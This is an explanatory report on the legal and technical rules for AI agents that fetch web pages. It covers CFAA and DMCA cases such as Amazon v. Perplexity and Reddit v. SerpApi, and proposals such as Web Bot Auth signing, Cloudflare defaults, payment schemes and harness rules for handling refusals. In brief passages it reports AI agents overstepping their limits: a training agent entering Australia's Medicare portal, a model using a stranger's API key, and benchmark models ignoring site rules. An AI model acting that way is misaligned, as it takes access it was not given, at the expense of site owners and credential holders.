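The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was supposed to use only for police work. The court ruled that he had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to open that part of the database, whatever his reason. It described the test as "gates-up-or-down": a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, or an area within it. In a footnote, the justices left open whether contracts and policies count as gates or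 only technical barriers do.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this to scraping in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn told it to stop and used technical measures against it. The court found serious doubt that the CFAA applied, because a page that anyone can open without a password has no gate. This ruling was preliminary. Later that year a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the companies settled.

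Signal Census' *Reddit v. SerpApi*, an unsigned commentary, goes too far in declaring that the CFAA "died as an anti-scraping weapon", because hiQ's victory concerned pages open to everyone. An agent that opens the newspaper's free report on the reservoir is probably safe from the CFAA even if robots.txt disallows the page, but one that enters the subscribers' area with a stolen password is not. The case is less clear when a server refuses one named fetcher, since the same page stays open to everybody else.

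### Amazon v. Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the CFAA and a similar California law over the Assistant, the agent built into the Comet browser. The Assistant compared products and placed orders inside customers' password-protected accounts, on their instructions. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon said Perplexity had agreed in 2024 to pause such shopping, then resumed it with an agent disguised as a normal Chrome browser. Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard* (2026) reports that Amazon also alleged Perplexity had continued after several cease-and-desist notices and had sent private account information to its own servers.

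It is not clear-cut that Perplexity "disguised" Comet's agent, as Amazon claims. Perplexity built Comet on the open-source code behind Chrome, so its requests resemble Chrome's even when a person is clicking. Amazon wanted Comet to send a user-agent string that would reveal when a customer had switched on the agent, which would have let Amazon block it. Perplexity decided not to send one, according to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*. Omitting an identifier is different from sending a false one, though Amazon could not identify the agent by its string in either case.

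Perplexity replied that its users had authorised the Assistant to act for them. In its appeal, it argued that the Assistant does nothing different from a person visiting Amazon in a browser (Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026)). The Assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), Perplexity said its own computers never entered Amazon's and compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a saved address, while Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers were directing the navigation, so the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's.

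On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order meant to apply until the case is decided. She found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit had already held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that a company could not keep entering Facebook with users' consent after Facebook had told it to stop. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* describes Chesney's order as the first to extend that reasoning to AI agents.

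The order never took effect, because the courts suspended it during the appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others filed a brief supporting Perplexity (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the judges to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

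On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Its reasoning ran as follows:

1. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it cannot be the one doing the accessing.
2. Under *Van Buren*, access means entering a computer system. The user's browser exchanged data with Amazon's servers, and Perplexity's servers never contacted them directly.
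3. The user was therefore the one accessing Amazon, with Perplexity's help, and Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that Perplexity had broken the law.

The judges did not have to decide whose permission counts. They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, and worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary shoppers criminals. But under their ruling, the shopper is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments accompany McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks what that means for users if Amazon sues them instead.

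The ruling covers less than the headlines suggested. The judges limited it to the Assistant's visits to Amazon on the evidence before them, and it depends heavily on where the requests came from. Fetchers such as ChatGPT-User and Perplexity-User contact websites from machines their companies run, so those companies could not easily argue that only the user had accessed the site. They would probably rely on *hiQ* instead:

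| Kind of visit | Machine that contacts the site | Best argument against a CFAA claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI browser on the user's computer, inside the user's account | The user's | The user is the one accessing the site (*Amazon v. Perplexity*) |
| Fetcher opening a public page | The AI company's | A public page has no gate (*hiQ*) |
| Cloud browser inside the user's account | The AI company's or a supplier's | Neither ruling settles this |

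Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026), but no court has found that Perplexity misled the judges.

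On 1 December 2026, a judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The difference between devices may depend on the same technical point as the August ruling. If the mobile version contacts Amazon from Perplexity's servers, the reasoning that protected the desktop browser would not apply to it.

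### Circumventing technical protection

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing a "technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure qualifies if, in its ordinary operation, it requires visitors to apply information, or go through a process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority before they can access the work. Circumventing it means avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing it without that authority. A plaintiff doesn't necessarily have to prove that anyone then infringed the copyright, though appeals courts disagree about whether the circumvention must be connected to infringement.

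Three lawsuits have tested this law against automated visitors:

| Case | Barrier | Main allegation | Rulings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziff Davis v. OpenAI | robots.txt | OpenAI reconfigured its training crawler to ignore the file | robots.txt is not an access control; claim dismissed |
| Reddit v. SerpApi | Google's SearchGuard | Scrapers bypassed it to take Reddit posts for Perplexity and others | Main circumvention claims may proceed |
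| Google v. SerpApi | Google's SearchGuard | SerpApi bypassed it to collect and resell search results | Dismissed in July and November 2026, with a further chance to amend |

Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable, CNET and IGN, accused OpenAI of scraping its sites even though their robots.txt files disallowed GPTBot. On 15 December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein rejected the section 1201 claim. He compared robots.txt to a keep-off-the-grass sign and ruled that disregarding such a request "is not 'circumvention'" (Courthouse News). He called the rules "merely requests" (quoted in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding*, Eric Goldman's blog).

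Ziff Davis tried to amend its complaint to allege that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to use robots.txt, that its employees then found that obeying the file hindered their work, and that the company changed GPTBot to ignore it. The judge in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2025) assumed all of this was true but still refused the amendment. He reasoned that a robots.txt file has no effect on a bot unless the bot's maker chooses to obey it, so a visitor doesn't need the owner's authority to get past it. The industry's habit of obeying the file did not change his conclusion.

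The order concerns a training crawler, but its reasoning does not depend on what a bot does with the page, so it would apply equally to a user-triggered fetcher. Another judge could still disagree, since a district court's ruling does not bind other courts.

Reddit's case involves SearchGuard, a Google system that actively tries to keep out automated visitors. Its tools include JavaScript challenges and CAPTCHAs, according to internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing*. In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three companies that collect web data, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Reddit (2025) alleges that the three companies got past SearchGuard to collect its posts from Google's search results, and that Perplexity used the material in its answers. Reddit puts the scale at almost three billion pages of results in two weeks,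 and says that Perplexity's citations of Reddit rose forty-fold after it told Perplexity to stop.

Reddit says it also set a trap. It created a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and the text appeared in Perplexity's search results within hours, according to Daring Fireball's *Reddit Files Lawsuit Accusing ‘Data Scraper’ Companies of Stealing Its Information* (2025). If Reddit's account is right, the text almost certainly reached Perplexity through Google. The trap can't show which company collected the text, or whether that company had to get past a bot check. Reddit infers that SerpApi was involved partly because SerpApi advertised Perplexity as a client.

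Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that buying scraped data is not circumvention and that a "daisy chain" of steps separated it from any wrongdoing (Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026)). In a ruling reported on 31 July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let the main claims against Perplexity and SerpApi go ahead (MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026)). He found that SearchGuard controls access as section 1201 requires, and he also kept a claim that SerpApi trafficked in circumvention technology. He dismissed another claim, under a provision about measures that restrict copying, because SearchGuard does not control what people do with content once they have it (Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026)).

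Engelmayer did not find that Perplexity or SerpApi had broken the law. Punto Informatico's *Reddit contro Perplexity e SerpApi, la causa può proseguire* quotes Perplexity's objection that Reddit wants to control public pages it doesn't own, using a security tool it didn't make, on behalf of users who never agreed. The objection is awkward for Reddit because its users generally keep the copyright in their posts, as Search Engine World's *Reddit’s DMCA Case Against Scrapers Survives, Despite Google’s Earlier Loss* notes.

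Google, which made SearchGuard, has done worse in court so far. On 20 July 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed its suit against SerpApi. She ruled that SearchGuard protects no work when a page of search results contains no copyrighted material, and Google cannot bring that claim again. For results that include licensed material, Google had not shown that the copyright owners authorised it to use SearchGuard on their behalf (Search Engine Journal's *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi*). Google amended the complaint, but the judge ruled against it again in November because it had not alleged enough to show that the material was creative enough for copyright (Weld, 2026, *Google Falls Short In Renewed SerpApi Scraping Suit*). She gave Google another 21 days to amend (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*).

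The Reddit and Google rulings conflict less than they seem to. Engelmayer noted that Google had referred only generally to its licences, while Reddit said that its agreement with Google expressly forbids some of the uses at issue. Reddit posts are also more obviously creative than a list of links. Neither judge ruled that a bot check can never be an access control or that scraping search results is lawful.

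The DMCA allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. SerpApi (2026) quotes its chief executive's calculation that Google's claim would come to at least $7.06 trillion, which is about 35 billion acts at $200 each. He offers the figure as proof that Congress never meant the law to work this way. That is a fair point about the damages rule, but it has little bearing on whether SearchGuard is an access control.

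After the Reddit ruling, getting past a CAPTCHA is much riskier for research agents than ignoring robots.txt. A California court had already found in *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007) that Ticketmaster would probably win a DMCA claim over software that got past its CAPTCHA. None of the three newer cases concerned a paywall. A server-side paywall seems to be the kind of barrier the DMCA covers because it requires a login, but a program may not have to bypass anything to read an article behind a client-side paywall.

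### Copyright and contract

Getting past a block is not in itself copyright infringement. A publisher has to show that someone copied its protected expression without permission and without a defence such as fair use. Evading a block can still increase the damages, because the statutory maximum rises from $30,000 to $150,000 per work when infringement is deliberate. Infringement also depends on what the agent takes. Copyright protects the newspaper's account of the meeting, but not facts such as the names of the councillors who voted against the reservoir.

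Several publishers suing Perplexity for copyright infringement also accuse it of evasion. In August 2025, the Japanese newspaper companies Nikkei and Asahi Shimbun sued in Tokyo, alleging that Perplexity had copied their articles despite technical measures meant to prevent it. The Chicago Tribune sued in New York that December and alleged that Comet bypasses its paywall to produce detailed summaries. The New York Times, which sued a day later, accuses Perplexity of taking material from behind its paywall. To judge the Tribune's claim, a court would have to look closely at how Comet got the text. "Bypass" may be the wrong word if the reader had a subscription or the paywall was client-side.

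A contract claim needs an agreement, and visitors who never log in may not have made one. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not stop Bright Data, a scraping company, from collecting public data while logged out. Reddit is nonetheless suing Anthropic in a California state court for breach of contract and trespass to chattels. The second is an old claim for interfering with someone else's property, which site owners now apply to their servers.

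Amazon's terms put it in a stronger position, since every shopper with an account has accepted them. The Ninth Circuit noted that its ruling leaves Amazon free to regulate its users' access through those terms. But these shoppers are Amazon's customers, and suing them would be bad business. Goldman sees a difficult choice. If courts strictly enforce every site's terms, people will have to research whether they may visit each page. But Amazon had clearly said it did not want these agents, and he asks why the law should not support that refusal.

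### The EU opt-out

European law gives robots.txt more weight, at least for training. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the rights holder has reserved that use. For online material, the reservation should be machine-readable. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

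The EU's code of practice for these providers, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and not to circumvent effective technical measures, including paywalls. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

These promises probably do not cover user-triggered fetchers. The code applies them to crawlers used for text and data mining and for training models. A fetcher that opens one page to answer one person's question does neither in the ordinary sense, so OpenAI can sign the code and still say that robots.txt "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User.

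The directive is less clear. It defines text and data mining as automated analysis of text or data to generate information, which could cover a research agent comparing 20 reports on a reservoir. If it does, the owner's opt-out applies to the agent's copies. An AI company could avoid the opt-out by showing that its agent isn't mining text, but it would then also lose the protection of Article 4 and need another exception or a licence for any copy that copyright covers.

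### The model's choice and the company's design

None of the US rulings described here distinguishes between a way around a barrier that a model chose and one that a company built. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the judges asked whether the user or Perplexity had accessed Amazon. They treated the Assistant as a tool, so it did not matter which clicks the model had chosen itself.

They left room for a different answer. As ZwillGen points out, they declined to decide whether a developer with more control over its agent might be the one accessing a site. A company that codes an automatic route past a block has a lot of control over that step. An autonomous model is harder to classify, because both the developer and the user have less control over its individual steps. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge in the renewed case indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees might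 be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). That would separate what the company's employees did from what its product did, which is a different distinction from the one between model and harness.

The trafficking rule in section 1201 comes closest to a test of design. It covers technology that a company designed primarily for circumvention or markets for that purpose, and technology with little other commercial use. A cloud browser advertised as solving CAPTCHAs is an easier target under this rule than a general-purpose model that works out a CAPTCHA on its own. Engelmayer did not have to address this difference because nobody disputed that part of Reddit's claim. In the Ziff Davis case, the judge assumed that OpenAI had deliberately reprogrammed its crawler, but OpenAI still won because robots.txt did not control access.

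Courts may eventually have to decide whether an AI company intended its agent's unauthorized access. The CFAA covers only intentional access, and a company that programs its harness to log in with other people's passwords plainly intends to do so. OpenAI could argue that it never intended its training agent to break into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. Australia has its own computer-crime laws, but a court applying a similar rule would have to decide whether giving the agent internet access was enough to show intent, given that OpenAI had already found, in May 2026, that another model had used a stranger's API key. The court could not attribute the access to the user, as the Ninth Circuit did, because the agent had no user.

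## What would let websites admit or refuse agents reliably?

A website has to decide whether to admit an agent before it sends the page, while courts rule on the visit long after it has ended. In autumn 2026, several large sites made that decision about consumer agents, with mixed results.

Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse agent twelve days after its launch. Meta had declined a request to remove the agent from the store, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had already announced that Muse's visits would "appear as your activity". It had also said that login details stay on a virtual machine reserved for each user, and that the model receives only placeholders for them. Search Engine Journal found no independent check of Meta's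 claim and no published evidence for Amazon's.

Walmart had the opposite problem, since it wanted Muse's customers but its bot checks stopped them. Other sites refused agents on purpose. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes a report by The Verge that Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licence, and that JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep agents out of customers' accounts. JPMorgan's finance chief said that some agents move money using shared passwords, which he called "not secure". It can be hard to tell from outside whether a site is banning agents or malfunctioning. The Verge reports that Delta prevents agents from booking tickets, for example, but Engadget says the airline didn't confirm that it deliberately blocks any.

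A site can therefore make two errors. It can admit an agent it doesn't want, or refuse one it does. If the site refuses every visitor flagged as a bot, better detection reduces the first error and increases the second. Suppose a shop gets 10,000 visits a day, 9,000 from people, 600 from agents it welcomes and 400 from agents it wants to keep out. Its detector flags 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. The shop admits 40 unwanted agents and refuses 540 welcome ones, along with 90 people. If the detector improves to 99%, only 4 unwanted agents get in, but the shop refuses 594 welcome ones. To reduce both errors, the shop has to know whose agent is visiting.

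### Signing each request

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that gives agents a way to identify themselves that others cannot easily copy. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft, which works like this:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at an address on its own domain.
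2. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to compute a signature. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting, the address of the public key, and the times when the signature was made and will expire.
3. The agent sends the signature with the request, along with a list of what it covers and the address of the key.
4. The site, or a security company working for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can save the key for later visits.
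5. The site applies its own rule for that operator, which may be to admit the agent, limit it, charge it or refuse it.

A valid signature proves that somebody holding a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major state explicitly that it doesn't identify the agent's operator and isn't evidence of good intentions or permission to enter. A site can often work out the operator from the domain. For example, Google's signed requests point to agent.bot.goog, and a site that knows Google controls this domain can be fairly confident the request is Google's. If the domain is unfamiliar, the site can learn only that the same party has come back. An operator can abandon an address with a bad reputation and set up another, and the protocol isn't designed to prevent this.

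If the signature covers only the site's name, anyone who intercepts the request can reuse the signature for any page on that site until it expires. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), the draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it does not check for reuse. An operator whose private key is stolen can only remove the matching public key from its directory and wait for each site to refresh its saved copy.

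Rented browsers make identification harder because the signature may identify the company that supplies the browser rather than the one running the agent. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore signs requests with one key for the whole service, although Amazon plans separate keys for customers. Lee and Becker propose that the supplier add a line to each request identifying the customer. Sites would then have to trust the supplier to identify the customer honestly.

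Some vendors overstate what signing can do. Browserbase has said signing will let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents, but the draft rules this out. Fingerprint, a bot-detection company, labels a scraping tool from Apify "Signed" in its *Detectable Bots Directory*, so a newspaper that admitted every signed visitor would admit that scraper.

A missing signature also doesn't show that a visitor is human or that a bot is hiding something. Google signs only some requests from Google-Agent, so Search Engine Journal's *Google Is Testing New Bot Authorization Standard* warns against treating unsigned requests as rogue. AI browsers that look like ordinary Chrome may not sign theirs.

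### How many agents sign?

Cloudflare proposed the Web Bot Auth protocol in May 2025. An IETF working group adopted it on 1 September 2026, but it remains a draft. Companies were already using it by then. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and Cloudflare checks signatures across its network. Akamai also checks them and lets its customers admit, challenge, delay or block signed visitors, according to its *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*. Google calls its own signing experimental. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google advises sites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses, host names and user-agent strings.

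Meta's Muse agent seems to have started signing some of its requests about three weeks after Amazon blocked it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura of DataDome saw signatures on some requests from Muse and one of Meta's crawlers starting about 12 October, though Meta had announced nothing. Segura gave no count, but he called the number of signed requests "relatively small" and said sites still need to detect agents by fingerprint. DataDome sells such detection, so it benefits from that advice, but the advice follows from the small number of signatures.

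If only half of the shop's 600 welcome agents signed and the shop admitted them, the original detector would still refuse 270 of the other 300. It would also still miss 40 unwanted agents if none of them signed. Signing therefore mainly reduces the number of welcome agents refused, which was the error Walmart made.

### Cloudflare's defaults

Many site owners will never write a rule for each operator, and Cloudflare now supplies default rules for whole classes of visitor. Since 15 September 2026, these defaults have refused visitors in the Training and Agent classes on pages with advertisements. Lee and Becker explain that an advertisement suggests the owner wants a person to see the page. Owners can instead block or admit a class everywhere.

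Gulf News' *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today* reports that the change applies to new domains and to existing customers on Cloudflare's free plan who had not chosen their own settings. These existing customers may not object to research agents, or may not know that their sites are refusing them.

On pages with advertisements, Cloudflare's defaults also block crawlers that combine search with AI training, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*. Cloudflare puts Googlebot in that group. A new newspaper that depends on readers from Google could therefore block Googlebot unless someone there changes the setting. Cloudflare wants Google to split its crawler in two, which would solve this problem, but until then site owners have to deal with it.

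Cloudflare has also stopped admitting verified bots by default. Admission now depends on the bot's class and the site owner's policy, as Help Net Security's *Cloudflare changes AI crawler access rules* (2026) explains. Verification now confirms only the bot's identity, which is closer to what a signature can prove.

Nobody appears to have published how many agents the defaults have turned away, or what happened to the sites' human traffic. The defaults also work only on agents that Cloudflare recognises. An AI browser that passes for a person isn't assigned to any class until Cloudflare detects it.

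### Paying for a page

A site can also offer to sell an agent a page instead of refusing it access. In July 2025, Cloudflare began a private test of its pay-per-crawl scheme, which uses 402, an old and rarely used HTTP status code that means "Payment Required". The scheme depends on sites being able to identify crawlers reliably, because they have to know which one to charge.

*Building an open Agentic Internet*, by Galilee, Papper and Galloni, describes how agents could pay sites for access. A user sets a budget once, and the agent pays sites from it through x402, an open payment standard. Each payment leaves a receipt that shows which agent fetched which page. The paper suggests that a recipe site that never profited from advertisements could do well by charging a fraction of a cent per visit.

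How much a website could earn by charging agents depends heavily on volume. At a tenth of a cent per page, a research agent that opens 40 pages to answer one question would cost its user 4 cents, which most people would probably accept. But a newspaper would need a million paid visits to earn $1,000. Galilee and colleagues, who work for the company selling the payment tools, give no revenue figures, and neither do Lee and Becker in their review of the scheme's first year.

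Charging per request also misses some of the value of a page. Chen and colleagues found that AI companies reuse a fetched page in answers to other customers, so a newspaper could be paid once for many answers. Cloudflare has since renamed its scheme Pay Per Use and changed the basis of payment from requests to use. This covers reused copies, but the publisher then needs a trustworthy count of how often an AI company used its article, and the AI company is the one that can see this.

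### Stating terms and preferences

Before an agent can pay or comply, it needs to know what the owner wants in a form that software can read. Cloudflare's Content Signals are one attempt. They are entries in robots.txt that permit or refuse search and training, and in July 2026 Cloudflare began testing a further entry with three levels:

- "Immediate" lets a program interact with the page but not store or reuse anything.
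- "Reference" also allows indexing, excerpts and links.
- "Full" allows summaries and reproduction.

Cloudflare added the middle level to the robots.txt files it manages for customers. Read strictly, this level would let a research agent quote a line from the newspaper's reservoir story and link to it, but not summarise it, although a summary is probably what the user wants. The entry is only a request, like everything else in robots.txt. But Cloudflare says it will withdraw verified status from bots that abuse these signals, so some operators that ignore them could lose access to many sites at once.

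Really Simple Licensing, a separate format launched in September 2025, lets a website owner publish a licence and a price that software can read. Companies can use it to find out how to pay, but they can also ignore it.

After the 2024 workshop of engineers, publishers and AI companies, the IETF set up a group in early 2025 to standardise the vocabulary owners use to state their preferences about AI use. By the end of that year the group had published drafts but no finished standard. A shared vocabulary would spare owners from stating the same preference in several formats. But neither it nor the opt-out that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI plan to honour would settle whether an agent may open a page, because both concern what happens to the content afterwards.

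### What an agent's builder can do

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file called agent-permissions.json, where a site lists what agents may do there. The paper distinguishes builders who are willing to follow a site's policies from those who will break them anyway, and suggests that many builders would probably comply if sites made it easy. That is a guess, and the models in *ScrapeBench* often read a site's rules without following them. A readable file therefore helps much more if the agent's harness enforces it.

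A harness that treats a refusal as final could follow rules like these:

| What the site returns | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| A robots.txt rule that names the agent's fetcher | Does not request the page |
| A plain refusal (403) | Stops and records the page as closed |
| A refusal that asks for a signature | Signs the request and tries once more |
| A price (402) | Pays within the user's budget, or asks the user |
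| A bot check | Hands it to the user, or stops |
| "Too many requests" (429) | Waits before trying again |

The second attempt in the third row doesn't break the rule, because the site has invited it. Meunier and Major's draft lets a site answer an unsigned request with a 403 code and ask for a signature. A harness that stopped at every 403 would not retry with the signature the site asked for.

The record of closed pages has to apply to every tool the model can use. Otherwise the model could use a rented browser to request a page that the ordinary fetcher had just failed to open. A developer who pays Firecrawl to fetch pages would also have to stop it from retrying automatically.

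The harness should then report the refusal plainly to the model, so the model can pass it on to the user. In the reservoir example, the answer might include a note that the newspaper does not admit automated readers and that the list of votes comes from the council's minutes. It could also include a link for the user to open, an offer to buy the article, or a way to read it through a subscription whose terms allow agents. The user then knows what the answer lacks and can decide whether to pay for the article.

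Some shopping products already do parts of this. Shopify's checkout lets an agent submit an order once the buyer confirms it, and returns control to the buyer when a step requires authentication. Meta has agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora, Best Buy and other retailers. In The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?*, Muse told a reporter after Amazon's block that the ban was unfair, but still refused to shop on Amazon. This one conversation doesn't show whether the refusal came from a rule set by Meta or from the model itself, or whether Muse would refuse every time.

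A product that stops at closed pages and reports them is at a commercial disadvantage, because it will answer fewer questions than a rival that gets around them, and users may not notice why. It will also sometimes give up at a site like Walmart, whose owner would have welcomed it. Signing requests and making agreements with site owners reduce this disadvantage, which is probably why companies with something to sell to retailers adopted these methods first.

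### Who gains from identified agents?

Critics worry that a few security companies will decide which agents can use the web. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signing in principle but objects that Cloudflare's approval programme is centralised, requires a minimum volume of traffic and delists agents that become inactive. A student's research agent could have a valid signature and still not qualify. Galilee and colleagues answer that the standards are open and that Cloudflare is "one option, not the whole stack". Any site can check a signature without asking Cloudflare, but most owners who rely on Cloudflare will use its list of approved agents. Lee and Becker call the loss of trusted status across Cloudflare's network "a deterrent with teeth", but the power to withdraw that status could also hurt an honest newcomer. Publishing the criteria, allowing appeals and letting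 owners choose among several lists would help. Cloudflare has promised a more open and transparent way to become verified.

Identification may also make anonymous browsing harder. Web Bot Auth identifies the agent, not the user, so thousands of people can share one company's signature. But Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the site, and sites that object to this may start asking for more information about the user. Cloudflare's proposed remedy, announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, is an anonymous token. A site that already knows a customer vouches for them, and their agent presents the token to other sites without revealing who they are. This would help people with an established account somewhere, but others may still face more checks. Lee and Becker acknowledge that their measures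 might not extend "beyond the users who can afford to be identifiable".

Access controls can also turn away people who rely on assistive tools. A screen reader usually works inside the person's own browser, so a rule against named agents should not affect it. A detector that judges typing and pointer movements is riskier, because someone who uses only a keyboard or a switch device may not move like most visitors. Someone who cannot easily use a website may also depend on an agent to read it or fill in its forms. Having the agent hand bot checks back to its user is a good rule for most people, but it could end the task for someone who cannot complete the check. A site can offer another way to prove a right to enter, or admit signed agents for essential services even if it refuses them elsewhere. None of the schemes described here measures how often it turns such people away.

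The hardest objection to answer is that these schemes favour operators who never identify themselves. Amazon can easily refuse an agent that signs its requests, while one that passes for Chrome might get in. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* replies that once willing agents have a proper way in, sites can concentrate their detection on the rest. In the shop example, the 600 welcome agents would no longer go through the detector, so the shop could make it stricter without turning them away. It would still risk refusing more of its 9,000 human visitors, who don't sign anything either. Signing benefits an honest operator only if enough sites admit agents that sign. On a site that refuses every outside agent, the operator gives up its disguise without gaining access.
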